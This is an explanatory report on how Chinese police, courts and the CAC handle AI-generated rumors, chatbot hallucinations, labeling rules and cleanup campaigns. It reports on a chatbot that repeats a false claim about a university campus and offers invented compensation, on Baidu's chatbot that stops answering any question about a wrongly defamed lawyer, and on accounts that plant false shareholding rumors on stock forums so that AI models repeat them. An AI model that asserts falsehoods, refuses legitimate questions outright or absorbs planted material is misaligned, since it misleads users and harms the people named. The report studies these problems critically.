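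The financial damage can be large, though it is hard to measure. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Video Causes Major Financial and Reputational Harm to Dongpeng Beverage* (2026), an AI-written entry in its database of AI incidents, describes a Shenzhen video maker who falsely claimed that the founder of a drinks company did not drink its product. The entry attributes a loss of more than 70 billion yuan in the company's market value to the video. Share prices move for many reasons, so this figure probably overstates the video's effect. Police detained the video maker as a criminal suspect.

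On August 18, the MPS published 14 more cases of rumors about businesses, most of them about cars. People used AI in only two, both involving fake crash videos. *AI-Generated Fake Videos Lead to Legal Action Against Xiaomi Defamers* (OECD, 2026) probably describes the same two cases, which began when Xiaomi complained to the police and ended with administrative detention and fines.

In three other cases, people made accusations about AI. A 28-year-old man in Yangzhou, surnamed Wang, claimed that a carmaker's official video of a drifting car was made with an AI tool. Police considered this a rumor and gave him an administrative penalty, according to *公安部网安局公布14起涉企网络谣言典型案例* (2026), the text of the cases published by the state broadcaster's 央视新闻. They also punished him for claiming that a car with driver assistance had hit a street cleaner, so the claim about the video may not have been enough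 for a penalty on its own.

A 44-year-old man in Shanghai made the same claim about a drifting video. He also accused a company of organizing smears against competitors, and police said he had attacked other users online. He was the only person on the list to face criminal compulsory measures. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) describes one person as "facing criminal charges", but the Chinese text does not mention a charge.

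Wrongly calling a genuine video fake can hurt a company, but it is an easy mistake now that convincing AI videos are common. Police said Wang had invented the claim to gain followers, which would make it deliberate. They did not explain how they knew he didn't believe it, or how they had confirmed that the video was genuine. The carmaker could settle whether the video is genuine by releasing the original footage. Someone who suspects a video is AI-made would be safer asking whether it is than saying so as fact, although the notices do not explain where police draw that line.

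Some of the other statements on the list are plain exaggerations, such as the claim that nine out of ten accidents involve one company's products. Police alleged harm to "order in cyberspace" in all 14 cases, although the police offense refers to public order. In nine cases, they also mentioned panic among the brand's users. A court that followed the narrow definition of rumor in the Chinese law-journal article on online rumors would require offline disorder, and none of the 14 descriptions includes any.

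### How many cases there are

Jiang Guoli, who heads the MPS's Criminal Investigation Bureau, told a government press conference on July 24, 2026 that police had investigated more than 170 cases of online rumors made with AI tools in the first half of the year and had dealt with more than 190 people, according to Xinhua's *China intensifies fight against AI-enabled crimes* (2026). *公安部：上半年共侦办利用AI工具生成网络谣言案件170余起* (王, 2026) uses the verb *chachu* (查处), which means to investigate and deal with someone. The verb can cover anything from a minor penalty to a criminal case, so the widely reported case count is not a count of convictions.

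The two numbers work out to little more than one person per case, so most of the cases probably involved individuals rather than groups like the one in Yantai. The AI cases are also a small share of rumor enforcement. Two weeks earlier, the ministry had announced more than 8,000 online rumor cases since the start of the year, as 法治日报's *今年以来全国公安机关共查处网络谣言案8000余起* (2026) reported. If police counted both kinds of cases the same way, AI was involved in about 2 percent. The true share may be higher, because officers can't always tell whether someone used AI to write a post.

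### What a published case can show

The police choose which cases to publish, though the MPS calls them "typical". The ten November cases equal less than 6 percent of the AI rumor cases from the first half of the year alone. The published cases are good evidence of what police want to discourage and the reasons they give for punishing it, but not of how often police detain people rather than fine them, or how many investigations end because the claim was true.

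The notices also leave out the accused person's account and usually the original post. *Police warn of criminal punishment for spreading fake AI-generated content*, a China Daily article by Jiang (2026), describes a case where this matters. An employee in Datong, surnamed Zhao, posted that a workshop explosion had burned a worker's entire face. Investigators concluded that there had been no accident at Zhao's company and that Zhao had made the text and video with AI. They may be right, but an employee would also be likely to know about an accident the company wanted to hide. The published account does not explain how the investigators ruled this out.

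The Wuhan police announcement of January 2020 is a reason for caution, because its readers could not have known that a largely accurate warning was circulating among the city's doctors.

Political cases may also be missing from the lists because publicizing them would spread the forbidden message. Some published AI cases do touch on politics, such as the fruit seller's fine and the fake war reports in OECD's *Chinese Police Crack Down on AI-Generated Misinformation Online* (2026). But none of the ten November cases involves criticism of the national leadership.

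Independent records offer a partial check. Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *China jails three for "picking quarrels" in ongoing assault on free expression* (2026) covers a pro-democracy activist, a columnist and a former police officer, whom courts sentenced to prison terms of two and a half to three and a half years. The former officer, Yang Shunmin, had published videos alleging abuses by local officials. The group found no public evidence that any of the three had broken the law, and its account mentions neither AI nor a rumor charge. In April, the group reported on a publisher convicted of illegal business operations and a blogger tried for picking quarrels. The 2025 report on internet freedom in China by Freedom House, an American civil liberties monitor, describes prison terms for online political activity but no AI rumor case.

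These records contain no example of an AI-related rumor charge over political speech, but this is weak evidence that police never use such charges against critics. The records cover only a few people, and there are other possible explanations. Police may prefer other charges for critics. Dui Hua, a group that tracks political prisoners, notes in *Elder Li Yingqiang Charged With Inciting Subversion After Church Crackdown* that authorities may use charges such as picking quarrels to make a political case less sensitive. Chinese models also refuse many political requests, so critics may have to write their own posts. And a human rights group may have no reason to record which software someone used.

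### Whether AI companies paid a price

None of the ten November notices names the AI tool or reports a penalty on its provider. The accounts of the Gansu, Shaoxing, Guangzhou, Shanghai and Yangzhou cases do not mention such a penalty either. In Gansu, the tool was ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not offer in mainland China. The Yangzhou case involved no AI tool, because the man's offense was to claim that a real video was fake.

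A case from Shehong, a county in Sichuan, raises the question of provider responsibility more directly. Police there found a post claiming that a supermarket worker had subdued a drunken man armed with a knife, but no such attack had happened. The user who posted it, surnamed Dong, had gotten the story from Doubao, a chatbot made by ByteDance. In the prompt, which police published, Dong asked for a recent news story about an act of bravery that was "true and based on verifiable evidence", along with an extremely sensational headline.

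Police said that Doubao invented the attack and that Dong thought it was real, believing that AI-generated content was truthful. They still gave her an administrative penalty for fabricating and spreading false information, and ordered her to delete it. Dong was careless, and she had joined writing groups to learn how to make money this way. She had posted similar stories for nearly a year and earned 15 yuan. But on the police's account, it is hard to see how she fabricated anything. Whether she "deliberately" spread a rumor depends on how police treat sincere belief, which Article 29 does not address.

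ByteDance also owns Toutiao, the platform where Dong posted the story. The 2023 Measures make ByteDance responsible, as a content producer, for Doubao's output. Jiang's article summarizes the Measures but reports no action against the company.

Regulators do penalize AI providers in other ways. In the first half of 2026, police inspected AI services more than 600 times and took more than 30 enforcement actions against providers, including warnings, correction orders and closures, 王 reported from the July press conference. Police also tested more than 1,500 AI applications and had companies fix more than 30,000 security risks, according to 法治日报. Neither report links these actions to a particular rumor, and many of the problems may have involved hacking or personal data.

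Companies that ran AI writing tools did lose a civil case in Hangzhou, where the operator of a social media platform sued over software that mass-produced fake product recommendations, according to the Hangzhou government's *China's first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case* (2026). The OECD's *China's First AI-Generated Fake Review Case Ruled* (2026) reports that the court found unfair competition and ordered two companies to stop the service and pay 100,000 yuan in damages. Dong's case differs because those tools existed to write recommendations by people who had never tried the product, whereas Doubao is a general-purpose chatbot that Dong had asked for a true story.

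## A false death rate and who answers for a model's error

In February 2025, several self-published accounts on Chinese social media claimed that 5.2 percent of people born in the 1980s had died by 2024. They cited China's Seventh National Census and said this generation was dying faster than people born in the 1970s. The state broadcaster CCTV reported that the number probably came from an "AI computation error". Police detained three people and warned six others who had passed the claim on. Whoever first asked a model for this number may have wanted an accurate one, unlike Ma, who made the fake bridge video and must have known that the bridge was standing.

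### Where 5.2 percent came from

A fact-checking platform in Shanghai refuted the claim on February 18. According to Sixth Tone, the platform pointed out that the census data dated from 2020, so nobody could use them to predict figures for 2024. This showed that the cited source did not support the claim, but it did not establish the true share, which Sixth Tone does not give either.

The published account doesn't identify the model or the prompt, so the exact error is unknown. But the claim confuses two measures. A death rate normally means deaths in one year, and if 5.2 percent of the generation died every year, half of it would be dead in 13 years. "One in 20 has died" refers to the share of all people born in the 1980s who have died, including those who died as babies. That share could be several percent even if people in their thirties and forties were dying at normal rates.

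The share is also hard to work out from a census, which mainly counts the living. It requires comparing survivors with births and adjusting for migration, and small errors can change the result a lot. If 97 people from a generation of 100 are still alive, the correct answer is 3 percent, but a model that starts from 102 births will get almost 5 percent. The arithmetic may also have been wrong, because language models tend to predict digits the same way they predict words unless they pass the sum to a calculator program.

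The comparison with people born in the 1970s should have raised suspicion, because older people normally die at higher rates and deaths in that group have had ten more years to accumulate.

### Why the duty to check fell on users

The CAC included this case in its 2025 list of AI rumors. It blamed such errors on "insufficient training data and unreliable sources" and warned that users who rely on a model's answers without checking them risk amplifying falsehoods. But the provider chooses the training data, and the 2023 Measures require it to take effective steps to make the data more accurate.

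MLex's *China unveils typical cases of cross-agency efforts to combat AI-generated rumors* (2025) reports that regulators also urged platforms to meet their content-review obligations and simplify their reporting channels. These are the duties of a company that hosts posts. In the death-rate case, there is no report of action against the company whose model may have produced the number.

Starting with the user is practical because police can trace an account, while the model was only a likely explanation for the false death rate. The user also decides whether a wrong answer stays private or reaches thousands of people. Here, a quick search would have shown that the census was more than four years old. These are good reasons to tell people to check a model's answers, but they don't show that someone who carelessly failed to check was lying deliberately.

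### Intent when the falsehood began in a model

Police traced the rumor to three people, surnamed Xia, Yin and Zhu. Sixth Tone does not report what they asked a model, if they used one themselves, or whether they believed the answer. Someone who asks for a shocking statistic to attract traffic, without caring whether it is true, is using the model to fabricate, while someone who asks an honest question and posts the false answer is repeating a hallucination. The posts could look identical, so police would need the chat log or other evidence about the user to determine which had happened.

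The crime of false disaster news covers dangers, epidemics, disasters and police matters. A generation's death rate is not clearly any of these, so the crime would be a poor fit even for a deliberate lie about it. The police offense, by contrast, covers any rumor. In February 2025 it did not explicitly require that the rumor be spread "deliberately", but since 2026 it has.

An ordinary case from July 2026 suggests that the new word has not changed much. After severe weather hit the city of Daye in Hubei, a man surnamed Cheng was passing a housing estate when he overheard that a nine-year-old child from the estate was still missing. He posted a video about it without checking, and it got more than 8,000 views before he deleted it the next day. According to China.com's *多人因捏造散布涉汛谣言被拘* (2026), the information was false and police detained him for three days for "fabricating facts" to disturb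 public order, though he had apparently made nothing up. In November, Xinhua reported that a 40-year-old man in Zhengzhou got a longer detention, eight days, for forging and posting a police notice about a family of five killing themselves.

If repeating hearsay from a passerby can count as fabrication, so can repeating a chatbot's answer. Police in Shehong treated Dong as a fabricator even though Dong believed Doubao's story about a knife attack. This punishes carelessness as if it were intent. A legislature could reasonably make it an offense to publish alarming claims without checking them, but Article 29 as written punishes deliberate conduct.

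Some AI models give false answers because people have planted false claims in their sources. Economic Daily's *莫让AI成为操纵市场的工具* describes rumors that various listed companies owned shares in DeepSeek. According to investors who traced the rumors, groups of accounts posted them on stock forums so that AI models would pick them up, then circulated screenshots of the models' answers as confirmation. The people behind the accounts sold their shares once the price had risen. When the commentary's writer asked a model whether one of the companies had invested in DeepSeek, it still gave a false answer. The people who planted the story clearly meant to deceive, unlike an investor who asked the same question and shared the same answer.

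### Careless users in civil court

Civil law handles carelessness more easily, because a person who negligently harms someone's reputation can be liable even if they didn't intend the harm. Three recent cases treat checking a model's output as the publisher's job.

In the first case, a user asked an AI tool for a video script about illness and healthy living after a livestreamer died. The user then told the tool to add material from online reports, and it searched several platforms and revised the script. The finished video claimed that the streamer had worked 15 hours a day and that the streamer's team had pressed for more broadcasts after a doctor advised rest. The agency sued for 30,000 yuan. The user submitted a screen recording to prove that the tool had written the script. The Beijing Internet Court's *AI生成不是免责事由* (2026) explains that the user had neither named nor checked the sources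 and could not show that the claims were true. The court ordered an apology and some compensation.

The recording may have shown that the user was sincere, but that was not a defense. It was enough that the claims damaged the agency and the user had no evidence for them. The court did not need to find that the model had hallucinated the claims. They might have come from the articles the model found, and some might even have been true.

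A court in Hangzhou's Binjiang district ordered a blogger to pay 30,000 yuan over an AI-written article that presented an unrelated firm as an important subsidiary of a well-known company. According to Workers' Daily's *“AI幻觉”一本正经地胡编乱造，侵权责任谁担？* (Liu, 2026), the court reasoned that the blogger wrote for profit and knew AI text might be untrue, but neither reviewed the article nor labeled it clearly. The actor Yang Mi won a similar case over AI-written claims about her love life. The defendant made handwritten and video apologies and paid damages, according to 猛犸新闻's *律师：AI造谣杨幂恋情已违法 侵权者不能甩锅AI* (2026).

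These rulings put much the same duty on users as the CAC's warning does. They don't involve detention, though, and someone has to show that the statement harmed a particular person or company. Nobody would have an obvious claim over a false death rate for an entire generation.

### The university campus in Hangzhou

The case behind the best-known Chinese ruling on a provider's liability began on June 29, 2025, when a man surnamed Liang, a relative of a student taking the college entrance exam, asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university. The chatbot gave false information about one of the university's campuses, and Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* describes that campus as nonexistent. When Liang objected, the chatbot repeated that the campus existed and offered him 100,000 yuan if the information proved wrong. After he pasted in admissions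 information from the university's website, its reply acknowledged the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

He sued for 9,999 yuan. The court dismissed the case in December 2025, and neither side appealed. Chinese media call the case the country's first lawsuit over an AI hallucination. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), written by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, notes that the full judgment was not public in February 2026, so the published accounts rely on what the court released.

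The court first found that the promise of compensation was not binding. An AI system cannot make a binding promise because it is not a legal person. The promise was not the company's either, since the company had not used the chatbot to communicate such an offer or shown that it would be bound by the output. The court also found that Liang could not reasonably rely on a randomly generated offer.

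The court then ruled that a chatbot is a service, not a product, so Liang had to prove that the company was at fault. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. According to Zhejiang Legal Daily (2026), the court reasoned that a chatbot has no single specific purpose or workable quality standard, that its text is not usually highly dangerous, and that a provider cannot adequately foresee or control each answer. The court also worried that strict liability would hold back the industry.

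The point about quality standards is fair when applied to accuracy, since even the national standard sets no maximum error rate. The argument about control is a less convincing reason to leave the loss with the user, who has even less control over the model than the company.

Liang claimed that he had missed a chance to apply and had spent money checking information and pursuing his rights. These were purely financial losses, without any injury to his person, property or reputation, so the false answer was not unlawful in itself. He had to show that the provider had breached a duty of care. The court described three such duties:

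- The provider must strictly review content that the law prohibits.
- It must clearly tell users that answers may be wrong, with a prominent warning when an answer could affect someone's safety or other major interests.
- It must use the accuracy measures that are common in the industry. Services in sensitive fields such as medicine or psychological counseling have to do more.

The company had put notices on the app's welcome page, in the user agreement and on the chat screen. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. The model had passed its security assessment and filing, which the court counted in the company's favor. But the filing is weak evidence that a model will avoid errors like the false campus, because the tests companies use to prepare for it mostly ignore ordinary mistakes.

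The court found no fault, no proof of a loss and no sign that the answer had influenced the application. Since Liang failed on all three points, the case is a limited guide to what would happen if a student missed a deadline because of a chatbot. The King & Wood Mallesons lawyers raise the harder question of how much more a provider must do to protect vulnerable users whom a hallucination could seriously injure or kill.

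Xiao Wan, a presiding judge at the court, advises people to use these systems as aids for writing and looking things up rather than as authorities. This advice is sensible but hard to follow when a chatbot repeats a false answer after the user has challenged it.

### DeepSeek's supposed apology

A few days after Liang's conversation, Chinese media spread another statement that a model had produced on a company's behalf, a supposed apology from DeepSeek to the actor Wang Yibo. According to OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation About Wang Yibo Highlights Risks of Model Hallucination* (2025), models including DeepSeek generated false claims linking Wang to a criminal case, and media repeated the fabricated apology without verifying it.

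DeepSeek is the name of both the company and its chatbot, which made the mistake easier. The chatbot's output was also already news. TechNode's *DeepSeek's popularity fuels concerns over misinformation* (2025) noted in March that topics such as DeepSeek's list of the most livable Chinese cities often trended on social media. A reporter used to quoting the chatbot could easily present its text as a company statement.

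Under the Hangzhou court's reasoning, an apology generated by a chatbot is not a statement by the company, just as the promise of 100,000 yuan to Liang was not. An editor could have asked the company or looked for the apology on its official channels. This failure of ordinary journalism could make later errors more likely, because a model that searches the web may find the news reports and treat them as confirmation. The OECD entry, which was written by AI, warns of such feedback loops.

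### A lawyer and another man's conviction

Baidu fared worse than the company in Hangzhou. In September 2024, Li Xiaoliang, a lawyer in Nanjing, found that Baidu's search engine was suggesting queries about his supposed prison sentence. For the query "how many years did lawyer Li Xiaoliang get", Baidu's AI answer gave three years for causing an explosion, beside a photograph of him in his lawyer's robe. The answer linked to a real judgment against someone else with the same name.

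A few days earlier, when asked how long he had been out of prison, the system had correctly answered that he was still practicing and that the question might rest on a misunderstanding. It could therefore get the facts right, but a small change in the question was enough to produce a false claim that he had been convicted.

Li complained to Baidu several times, then sued. Baidu argued that the answer depended heavily on his query, that its model had trouble distinguishing people with the same name, and that the company could not have foreseen the harm. It also asked for protection as a neutral technology provider. Li replied that he had only clicked the searches Baidu recommended. A district court found Baidu at fault for combining the text and photograph into a false statement about him, and Nanjing's intermediate court upheld the ruling. The courts did not hold Baidu liable for the recommended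 searches.

Li had asked for 150,000 yuan in lost earnings, damages for distress, and an apology at the top of Baidu's home page for eight months. He got a written apology and no money. 法治日报's *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026) reports that the court considered how new the technology was and what Baidu had done to fix the problem. Xu Minchuan, a law professor at Southeast University, argues there that companies know hallucinations are a built-in risk, so being unable to predict a particular one should not excuse them.

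The two rulings are reasonably consistent. The law protects reputation more strongly than Liang's financial interests, and falsely reporting a conviction is an obvious danger for any system that summarizes court records by name. Warnings also work differently in the two cases, because a notice that answers may be wrong gives the reader a chance to check them but does little for a lawyer whose potential clients see his photograph beside a prison sentence.

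Baidu did not apologize within the court's ten-day deadline. Li had to apply for enforcement, and he had received a letter of apology by September 22, 2026. Baidu also applied for a retrial. 网易's *“AI智能回答”误称律师“获刑三年”被认定侵权* (2026), a report from Red Star News, adds that Baidu's chatbot had stopped answering questions about Li. When a reporter asked who Li was, it replied that it had found no directly relevant content, though it answered questions about other lawyers.

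### Reasonable care and banned output

The Hangzhou court asked whether the provider had been careful. The final text of the 2023 Measures dropped the draft's demand that all output be "true and accurate", but Article 4(1) bans false and harmful information no matter how careful the provider is. In principle, a provider could do everything the court expects and still break the ban.

Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, offers a way to reconcile them. In a comment published with Zhejiang Legal Daily's report, he reads the judgment as creating a duty of result for prohibited content, so the provider is at fault as soon as its model generates any. For accuracy, he sees only a duty of conduct, which the provider meets by taking reasonable measures. Cheng's reading may go further than the court did, because a provider that reviewed its output properly but missed something might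 still have met a duty to review strictly.

The outcome depends on what kind of false answer the chatbot gives. An answer that invents a campus is merely inaccurate. An answer that falsely says someone was convicted of a crime harms that person's reputation, which the Measures also protect, so courts and regulators both have reason to want it removed. Unconfirmed claims about disasters or public policy are harder to judge. If a chatbot repeats one but clearly warns that it is unconfirmed, a civil court might well consider that reasonable care, even if a regulator later treats the answer as banned content.

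In no reported case has a court cleared a provider and a regulator punished it over the same answer, so the conflict is still theoretical. The possible penalties differ greatly, however. Baidu lost in two courts and had to write a letter. Under the amended Cybersecurity Law, a company that fails to stop prohibited information can be fined up to 10 million yuan in the worst cases. Other forbidden output can lead to prison. On December 3, 2026, a Shanghai court kept sentences of four years and 18 months in a case over an AI service's obscene content, according to 百姓关注's *国内首例AI服务涉黄案二审宣判AI涉黄案二审判决修改被告人罪名* (2026).

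Some Chinese experts cited in 法治日报 want providers to check sensitive claims, such as accusations of crime, against authoritative databases or several independent sources. Such a check would have helped Li, because court records can show which Li Xiaoliang went to prison. It would work badly in a new epidemic if providers treated the health commission's latest bulletin as the authoritative source.

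Blocking a subject takes less work than either kind of checking, and it protects a company from both courts and regulators. Baidu has not explained why its chatbot stopped answering questions about Li, but the block probably prevents another false claim that he was convicted. It also hides accurate information about his work and affects other people with his name. Neither the Hangzhou court nor the Nanjing courts had to decide whether a needless refusal to answer can be a failure of care. Li may ask a court to decide this, since he has said he might sue Baidu again over the refusals.

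## The 2025 and 2026 campaigns on labels and AI misuse

Police handled just over 170 cases of AI rumors in the first half of 2026, and courts have ruled on only a handful of errors by models. The CAC works on a much larger scale, and reported removing more than 11 million items in a single campaign against AI misuse between late April and early September 2026. False information was only one of the campaign's targets, which also included pornography, violent cartoons, rewritten classics and missing AI labels.

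### How a campaign works

The CAC runs its cleanups under the name Qinglang (清朗, "Clear and Bright"), which China Daily (2025) describes as an annual initiative for a cleaner and safer internet. Each year the CAC runs several special campaigns on subjects it chooses, usually for a few months each. In February 2025, it made AI misuse a central focus.

A campaign starts with a notice listing its targets. The Cyberspace Administration of China's (CAC) *Notice on Launching the "Clear and Bright" Special Campaign* (2026) opened a two-month campaign against malicious hype about companies. The CAC addressed the notice to the Communist Party's cyberspace offices in every province, which pass the demands on to the platforms in their area. The platforms then search their own services, delete posts, close accounts and publicly announce what they have done. At the end of a phase, the CAC adds up the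 results and publishes examples as a warning to others.

These examples contain little detail. In the CAC's notice of September 2, 2026, asterisks hide part of each account name. Six of the seven groups of examples end with the same statement that the accounts have been dealt with "in accordance with the law and agreements" (依法依约). The agreements are presumably the platforms' terms of service, which let a company close an account without a decision by the police or a court. This makes a campaign fast, but it also means that a content moderator with a quota of posts to get through, or a program, may decide whether a post is false.

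### What the Labeling Measures require

Much of the recent enforcement concerns labels that mark content as made by AI. In March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and three other agencies published the *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence*, usually called the Labeling Measures. The rules took effect on September 1 of that year and require two kinds of label, notices and embedded data.

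People can see or hear the first kind of label. A provider whose service could confuse the public must put a notice in or beside AI-written text, on images, and on the opening frame of a video and around the player. For audio, it can use a spoken notice or a pattern of sounds. The second kind of label is in a file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with the content. It records that AI made the content, the provider's name or code, and a reference number. A mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, sets out the technical methods.

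Platforms have to check what their users upload, and the wording of the warning depends on the evidence:

- If the metadata identify the content as AI-made, the platform tells viewers that it is.
- If the metadata show nothing but the user declares the content AI-made, the platform warns that it may be.
- If neither applies but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it marks the content as suspected AI.

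Users must declare AI content when they publish it. They can ask a provider for a copy without a visible label, but they must first accept responsibility for labeling it. The provider must record who received the copy and keep that record for at least six months. App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate content and check their labeling documents. The Measures also forbid anyone to maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide a label, or to supply tools for doing so. They leave penalties to other laws.

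The labeling system works best for people who are not trying to deceive anyone. Someone who wants viewers to believe in a fake disaster will not declare that it is AI-generated, so the platform has to detect it. A screenshot loses the original file's metadata, and text pasted into a post never had any. The CAC decided against requiring hidden labels in text or watermarks in media files because they were technically difficult or could raise costs, according to the official questions and answers in Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*. An anonymous lawyer quoted there doubts that platforms and regulators have reliable tools for recognizing unlabeled AI content.

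### Origin and truth

The CAC said labels were meant to establish which content is AI-made, who generated it and where it came from. These facts don't establish whether a claim is true, but officials and their advisers often treat origin and truth as the same question. Wu Shenkuo, a law professor at Beijing Normal University, has said that labels can help audiences quickly identify whether information is authentic, according to Geopolitechs. Four posts, three of them from 2026 cases, show how little a post's origin can reveal about its truth.

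| Post | Made with AI? | Accurate? | AI label required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the Zhangjiajie glass bridge collapsing | Yes | No | Yes |
| Old flood footage passed off as a new flood in Wuhan | No | No | No |
| Carmaker's drifting video that a man in Yangzhou called AI-made | No, according to police | Yes | No |
| Chatbot's correct summary of a flood warning | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The flood footage comes from the Joint Rumor-Debunking Platform's roundup for May 2026, which also covers fake floods in Xiangyang and Jiaozuo. In all three cases, people had spliced together clips from other places or earlier years, so even a perfect system for labeling AI content would have missed the videos.

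A label is most useful when a picture is the only evidence for a claim. Few people would have canceled a trip if they had seen "AI-generated" across the picture of the collapsing bridge. Labels are much less useful for text. The same roundup describes a false report that regulators had summoned or opened cases against eight electric car makers for restricting their batteries. Social media accounts had used AI to invent the list. A label would have given readers a reason to check the report, but they would still have needed the car industry association's denial to find out that it was false, because an AI-written article about a real investigation would have carried the same label.

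A platform's software can also wrongly mark a witness's video of a real accident as suspected AI, and viewers may then dismiss it. The Measures do not set out a way to contest such a warning. They do let a platform express doubt about who or what made a video. China's rumor law has no equivalent for claims, such as a category for reports that are unconfirmed but worth knowing about.

### From the 2025 campaign to the ByteDance penalties

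The first Qinglang campaign devoted to AI misuse began on April 30, 2025, and was supposed to last three months. Its first phase covered illegal AI applications and labeling, and its second covered impersonation, rumors, false information and pornography (China Daily, 2025). Wininger, in *China Launches Special Campaign*, writes that the CAC also wanted platforms to get better at detecting AI content.

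In June, the CAC announced that the first phase had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 items and penalized about 3,700 accounts. MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025) mentions face swapping, voice cloning and inadequate labels among the targets. The 960,000 figure is therefore a poor measure of AI rumors, which the CAC had left mainly to the second phase. Some of the products had skipped the required filing. Shanghai's regulator penalized three apps for this, according to The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026).

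The CAC targeted unlabeled AI content again in February 2026, when it announced penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items. TechNode lists invented stories, impersonation of public figures and fake incidents among the violations. The unlabeled content was often also false, since the accounts had presented AI-made events as real.

Other removals that spring had little to do with false claims. China's broadcasting regulator ran its own campaign against AI-altered versions of classic television dramas, revolutionary stories and heroic figures. Viewers are unlikely to think a video is news if it shows a character from a classic novel firing a machine gun. Platforms had taken down nearly 29,000 videos by March 31, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 9)* (2026).

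On April 28, the CAC named three ByteDance products that had failed to label AI content effectively: the video editor Jianying (known abroad as CapCut), the app Maoxiang (Catbox) for creating and talking to virtual characters, and the image and video generator Jimeng (Dreamina). Jiang (2026), in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*, reports that the products had violated the Cybersecurity Law as well as the rules on generative AI and labels. Local regulators summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalized the staff responsible. Reuters noted that the CAC gave no details of the penalties, so it is unclear whether anyone paid a fine.

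When ByteDance's chatbot Doubao invented a knife attack, by contrast, police punished the user, with no reported action against the company. One reason may be that a missing label is much easier to prove. An inspector can generate a video, download it and look for the notice. To penalize a company for a false answer, a regulator has to establish what happened and then decide how much care the company owed.

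### The four-month campaign of 2026

Two days after naming the ByteDance products, the CAC launched a longer campaign. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) lists disinformation, harm to minors and distortion of classic literature among the campaign's targets. Another target was "digital swill", the CAC's term for low-grade AI content with muddled logic, harmful values or distorted cultural stories. The CAC also planned to check whether companies had registered their models, how they reviewed content, and whether their training data were secure.

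As in 2025, the campaign began with AI products and moved on to what people published with them. The CAC reported the results of the first phase in its notice of July 6 and the results of the second in its September notice.

| Results announced | Items removed | Accounts penalized | Products or services dealt with |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025, first phase | Over 960,000 | About 3,700 | Over 3,500 AI products |
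| February 2026 | Over 543,000 | 13,421 | Not given |
| July 2026, first phase | Over 6 million | Over 26,000 | Over 14,000 AI products |
| September 2026, second phase | Over 5.61 million | Over 49,000 | Over 2,400 websites, apps and other services |

The September figures must cover only the later phase of the campaign, because the CAC had already counted a larger number of removals in July. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports them without mentioning the earlier phase, so they are easy to mistake for the campaign's total. Together, the two phases come to about 11.6 million items and 75,000 accounts, provided that the CAC did not count anything twice.

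### Accounts and model providers

Nearly all the examples in the September notice are social media accounts. One group used AI to create fake disaster and rescue scenes, invent news, spread superstition and sell products to older people through digital presenters. Others impersonated celebrities, made violent videos or promoted software that runs fake accounts. The CAC treats all of them as people misusing a tool and does not name the tools they used.

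Only the seventh group concerns AI services themselves. The CAC found sexual and other harmful material in the cover images, descriptions and conversations of several chatbots with their own characters. If operators refused to correct the problem, regulators could warn or fine them, remove the app or close the service. None of the published examples involves penalizing a company for a false answer from its model.

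The CAC reported changes to the large chatbots rather than penalties. It said the companies behind Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie Bot had reviewed raw training material more strictly, tightened limits on prohibited output and done more to apply labels. It covered all four in one sentence, without examples of what the chatbots now refuse or error rates from before and after. A company could meet this description by making its chatbot more accurate or by having it avoid more subjects.

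The July notice is slightly more specific about other companies:

- Alibaba improved its keyword blocking and its digital fingerprints, which recognize copies of known material.
- Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, built a system to review text and other media together and double-check conversations in which a user's intent changes partway through.
- Huawei's app store began checking whether generative AI apps had completed their filing and labeled their output.

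Fingerprints, like keyword libraries, only help with fakes that someone has already identified. Regulators in Zhejiang also asked companies to improve how their systems judge meaning and to run frequent regression tests. These tests repeat earlier questions to see whether a corrected fault has returned, so they too only help with problems that someone has already identified.

### Data poisoning

The 2026 campaign added data poisoning as a target, which the 2025 campaign had not singled out. Data poisoning means planting false material where AI systems will pick it up, so that chatbots repeat it. The rumors about companies that supposedly owned shares in DeepSeek followed this pattern. MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026) lists data poisoning among the emerging risks that the CAC added that year, along with threats from digital humans and AI agents.

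数据猿, a Chinese publication on the data industry, traces public concern to two official sources. State television's annual consumer-rights show exposed businesses that took money from sellers to make chatbots recommend the sellers' products. The Ministry of State Security then warned that hostile foreign forces were using similar methods to make models produce rumors and distort facts.

The commercial cases are a good target for regulators because somebody intends to deceive, and neither the person asking the chatbot nor the company running it may know. Punishing whoever planted the information is fairer than punishing a user like Dong, who believed what the chatbot wrote. But companies can also legitimately make accurate information about their products easier for AI systems to find, and the boundary between the two practices depends partly on whether the information is true.

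The ministry's warning is harder to turn into a rule. A developer told to keep hostile rumors out of its data needs some way to recognize them, and the easiest is to compare the data with official statements. An accurate foreign report that contradicts a Chinese death toll could then look like poisoned data. Neither of the CAC's notices gives an example of a poisoning case. The July notice reports the removal of nine open-source datasets that broke the rules, but it does not name them or explain what was wrong with them.

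According to the July notice, DeepSeek responded by building anomaly detection into the collection and early processing of its data. This software looks for samples that differ from the rest, as planted material sometimes does. A doctor's message about SARS in Wuhan would also have looked unusual in December 2019, so someone needs to examine what such a filter catches.

### Military stories and creator agencies

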